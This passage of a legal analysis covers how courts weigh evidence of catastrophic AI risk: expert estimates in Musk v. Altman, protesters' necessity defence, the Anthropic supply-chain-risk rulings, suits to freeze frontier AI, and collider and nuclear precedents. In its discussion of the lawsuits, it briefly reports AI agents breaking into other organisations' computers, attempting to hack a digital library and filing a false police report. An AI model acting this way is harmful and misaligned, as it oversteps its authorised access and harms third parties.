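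That share exceeds one half only when U is above 2. In the invented trial of novices, U was 1.5, so the share was one-third, and the other two-thirds of the people who succeeded with AI would have succeeded anyway. Active Site's pooled estimate of 1.42 gives a share of about 30%. With figures like these, the victim of an AI-assisted attack could not show from the statistics alone that the attack would probably have failed without the model. Records of the attacker's conversations might be stronger evidence, for instance if they showed that the model corrected a mistake that would have ruined the plan.

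Private plaintiffs in federal court also need standing. They must show an actual or imminent injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. This is hard for someone who fears a disaster that would affect everyone. State courts set their own rules on standing.

Plaintiffs who want a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues, have to show more. A federal judge considers whether they are likely to win, whether they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. This is a serious obstacle for anyone worried about a small chance of an enormous disaster, because few judges would call a disaster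 with a 1% chance likely, even though the expected harm might easily justify a precaution.

Companies have to meet the same test. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company failed to get a state law on disclosing training data suspended, partly because the judge thought it had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals".

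### Extinction estimates in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying its charitable purpose in pursuit of profit. One of his experts was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell's testimony.

*Pretrial Order No. 2*, issued in March 2026 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, admitted three of Russell's four opinions. The jury could hear that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks unless people learn to understand and control it better, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite the risks. Russell had not assessed OpenAI's safety practices, but the judge thought the testimony could still help jurors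 decide whether the company had broken its commitments.

The judge excluded the fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody adequately addressed them. The dispute was mostly about numbers. At a hearing that month, Local News Matters reported, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell put the risk to humanity at 1 to 3% a year over ten years, or 10% to 26% in total. The lawyer argued that this had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their families. Musk's side replied that it had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed, not to put a figure on it. The judge held that Russell would merely be passing on other people's claims, because he did not adopt those estimates. She also found that such unsupported probabilities would be unfairly prejudicial.

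In the same order, the judge let Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, present a rough estimate that 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. OpenAI objected that he had used no accepted method and had picked convenient factors. The judge allowed the testimony because he had explained why each factor mattered and how together they led to his range. She left the jury to decide how much weight the estimate deserved.

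The two rulings suggest that a judge may tolerate a lot of uncertainty in a number if the witness can explain how they reached it. That would favour someone like Righetti, who could defend each of the six inputs behind his estimate of epidemic risk. A witness who only quoted a panel's median would be closer to Russell's position. But the order is one trial judge's ruling in a dispute about a charity, and it does not bind other courts.

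Gonzalez Rogers limited talk of extinction during the trial as well, partly because the trial was not about AI safety. The case was decided on the statute of limitations, so it produced no finding about whether Russell's warnings were correct.

### Protesters who pleaded necessity

Members of the protest group Stop AI, who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, wanted a criminal jury to consider the danger from AI. They planned a necessity defence, which excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. In November 2025 an investigator for the city's public defender served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a public event.

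The necessity defence shifts the burden of proof to the defendant, who in California must show that, more likely than not, they acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, created no greater danger than the one they avoided, and reasonably believed that the act was necessary. Protesters rarely succeed with it. A catastrophe that might come in two years or in twenty is hard to describe as an emergency, and people who oppose AI development can lobby, campaign or sue.

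The prosecution ended in a conviction in 2026. Jurors don't give reasons for a verdict, so the conviction is poor evidence of what they thought about AI. A juror could believe that AI might end humanity and still doubt that blocking a doorway would prevent it.

### Two courts and one supplier

In *Anthropic v. Department of War*, the government was the party warning of a danger, in this case sabotage. The case concerned a supplier's conduct, not whether a model could help someone make a weapon. It is still useful here because the judges had to decide how much evidence officials need before they act on a feared future event.

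The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to bring its challenges in separate courts.

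Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". The entire rationale for the designation was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although the department's regulations required an assessment by its intelligence under secretary. Michael wrote the memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

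According to the memorandum, Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Michael told the court that such interference was reasonably likely, but in a second declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

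The remaining claim was that officials could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin found no "articulable basis" for suspecting that the company would sabotage its product, even with the greatest possible deference to the government. She also thought officials had not acted as if they distrusted the company. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, Michael was still negotiating the day after the designation, and agencies later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model. The law required the department to consider less drastic measures, and nothing in the record showed that it had.

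Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for the department's decision. The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over a military operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin had given such incidents little weight. In the one she discussed, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

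The courts disagreed partly because the laws before them are worded differently. The law before Lin covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority looked at what Anthropic does, not why. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, considers this reading far too broad. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the law to deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

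The judges also drew different conclusions from the difficulty of predicting what AI models will do. Lin required a specific reason for suspicion, arguing that if every model is a black box, this does not justify singling out one supplier. At the appeals court's hearing in May, two judges suggested that an unpredictable tool from a supplier the government did not trust was enough of a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The appeals court in effect let the department act on its own uncertainty.

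Neither decision settles how much evidence the government would need to take a dangerous model off the market. Officials have more freedom to choose their own suppliers than to stop others from buying a product. But Lin relied on what officials wrote before they acted and gave little weight to later explanations, an approach that would pose problems for a secret order such as the one against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026.

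The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

### Requests to stop development

Two pending lawsuits ask judges to take much more drastic action. Florida sued OpenAI under its consumer-protection law in June 2026, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court that September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September, the state's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the motion relies on the Hugging Face breach and other agent incidents. The attorney general also cites OpenAI's own calls for regulation, arguing that the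 defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

The motion was still undecided in mid-November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*. OpenAI has since said that it has paused training its most capable models until it adds safeguards. The pause may make an injunction seem less urgent, but it is voluntary and OpenAI can end it at any time.

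The other lawsuit goes further. On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best on that date, and from letting AI direct research into stronger AI (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). To enforce such an order, a court would have to decide what "more capable" means, and would then need some form of capability threshold and a test for it.

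The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop business practices that are unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
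- releasing models that break into other organisations' computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control

The hacking claim looks the most promising, because unauthorised access to computers is already illegal and both OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that their agents gained such access. A judge who accepted the claim could also order better containment without freezing development. But computer-crime laws usually require someone to have acted knowingly, and it is unclear who did so when nobody told the agent to break in. No law forbids building artificial general intelligence, so that part of the case depends on a judge finding it unfair or a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights.

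A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to spend staff time countering the practice. The nonprofits may therefore be able to sue on the basis of modest spending, even though the harm they want to prevent is human extinction.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence consists of statements by the companies' leaders. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have a legal duty to warn investors of risks and good reason to mention even remote ones, so the filing is better evidence that Anthropic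 takes the danger seriously than that a catastrophe is likely.

The complaint also describes several less serious incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It relies mostly on news articles for these, which are enough to start a lawsuit but usually not to prove its claims. In *Musk v. Altman*, Gonzalez Rogers excluded a newspaper article because nobody who wrote it would testify. To prove the incidents happened, the nonprofits would need company records or witnesses.

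As of 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. Bot Mutiny notes that the companies also face a separate lawsuit, which accuses four of them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

### When a system card becomes an admission

Courts usually exclude out-of-court statements as hearsay if a party offers them to prove that they are true. An exception lets a party use its opponent's own words against it. California applies this exception to a company's statements when the company authorised the speaker. A system card easily qualifies, because the company publishes it under its own name. A court can admit the statement without an expert to defend the method behind it, so a plaintiff could use a developer's finding about its model even if the same finding from an outsider would fail the reliability test.

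What an admission proves depends on its wording. OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold is a direct statement about what the model can do. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make known weapons. That admits uncertainty but does not show that the model was dangerous, and Anthropic could explain in court that it was being cautious.

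The weaker statement could still matter a great deal in a case about what the company knew. Suppose a developer advertises a model as safe while its system card says that serious help with weapons cannot be excluded. A state that sues over misleading advertising, as Florida has, could use the card to show that the company knew about the problem, whether or not the danger was real. The developer would find it harder to use the reassuring parts of its own card, because the exception covers only statements used against the party that made them. It can ask for enough of the card to put a quotation in context, but otherwise it will usually need a witness.

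The exception also has limits for plaintiffs. OpenAI's card is an admission by OpenAI, not Google, which matters in a suit against five companies. Former employees do not speak for the company either, and Gonzalez Rogers excluded a former OpenAI executive's posts about leaving the company. Some quotations in the November complaint have a similar weakness. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but OpenAI was not founded until that December.

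Whether a court admits Amodei's 25% estimate can depend on who is being sued. As an expert witness, Russell could not pass on industry leaders' figures, but in a suit against Anthropic the estimate would be a statement by the company's own chief executive. A judge might still exclude it as too prejudicial, and it would prove only what Amodei believes, not that he is right.

Using system cards in this way could make them less informative. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs prove negligence with safety measures a company adopted after an accident, because that would discourage companies from making improvements. This rule does not protect warnings the company wrote before any harm occurred, so lawyers may advise developers to publish less or use vaguer language. The reporting duties in California's SB 53 limit how much developers can omit or leave vague.

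### The collider and the nuclear plant

Before AI, the best-known attempt to prevent the end of the world through the courts concerned the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop it from starting, fearing it would create a black hole or some other object that could destroy the Earth. They argued that the American government, which had helped pay for the machine, should first have studied its environmental effects.

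The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the physics was sound. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project, so the law on environmental reviews did not apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, holding that a "speculative fear of future harm" did not give Wagner standing and that, even if the Earth were destroyed, the lack of an American environmental report would not be the cause.

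Germany's constitutional court rejected a similar complaint the same year. It held that the complainant had to give a coherent account of how the experiments could cause the feared disaster, however large that disaster might be. Like the Benzene and Pfizer rulings, the decision limits how far an imagined catastrophe can justify a precaution.

Physicists also had unusually good indirect evidence that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at even higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying them. There is no comparable evidence for AI. The German court's objection also does not fit AI misuse very well, because researchers can describe in some detail how a model might help an attacker, although they cannot say how often it would.

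A 2006 nuclear case, *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC*, is a closer comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had refused to consider the possibility of a terrorist attack in its environmental review of a utility's plan to store spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. A federal appeals court rejected all four of the agency's reasons for refusing.

| The NRC's reason | The court's answer |
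|---|---|
| An attack is too remote from the decision to license the store | The agency had not shown that an attack was remote and highly speculative, and it was working hard to prevent one |
| Nobody can calculate the probability | An agency can assess a risk without putting a number on it |
| The law does not require a worst-case analysis | Considering an attack does not mean assuming the worst possible one |
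| A public review would reveal sensitive information | The agency can keep details secret and still study the risk |

All four reasons closely resemble arguments made in the debate about AI. The court's first answer could be the most useful to someone suing over AI, because the court used the agency's own precautions as evidence that the threat was real enough to study. Similarly, a developer that spends heavily on filters against biological misuse would find it awkward to call that misuse pure speculation.

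The court only ordered the NRC to consider an attack and did not forbid the storage facility. The agency did a further assessment, again found no significant effect on the environment, and survived another challenge in 2011. Another appeals court disagreed with the 2006 ruling in a 2009 case about a New Jersey reactor. It held that a terrorist's decision to attack breaks the causal link between the licence and the harm. An AI company could make the same argument about a criminal who misuses its model.

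Federal law also required the agency in the Diablo Canyon case to study the effects of its decision, and the residents could ask a court to enforce that requirement. No federal agency currently has to approve an AI model before its release, so there is usually no such decision to challenge. The MONITOR Act would create one. If a regulator then approved a model without considering whether it could help someone make a weapon, a court could send the decision back without deciding how dangerous the model was.
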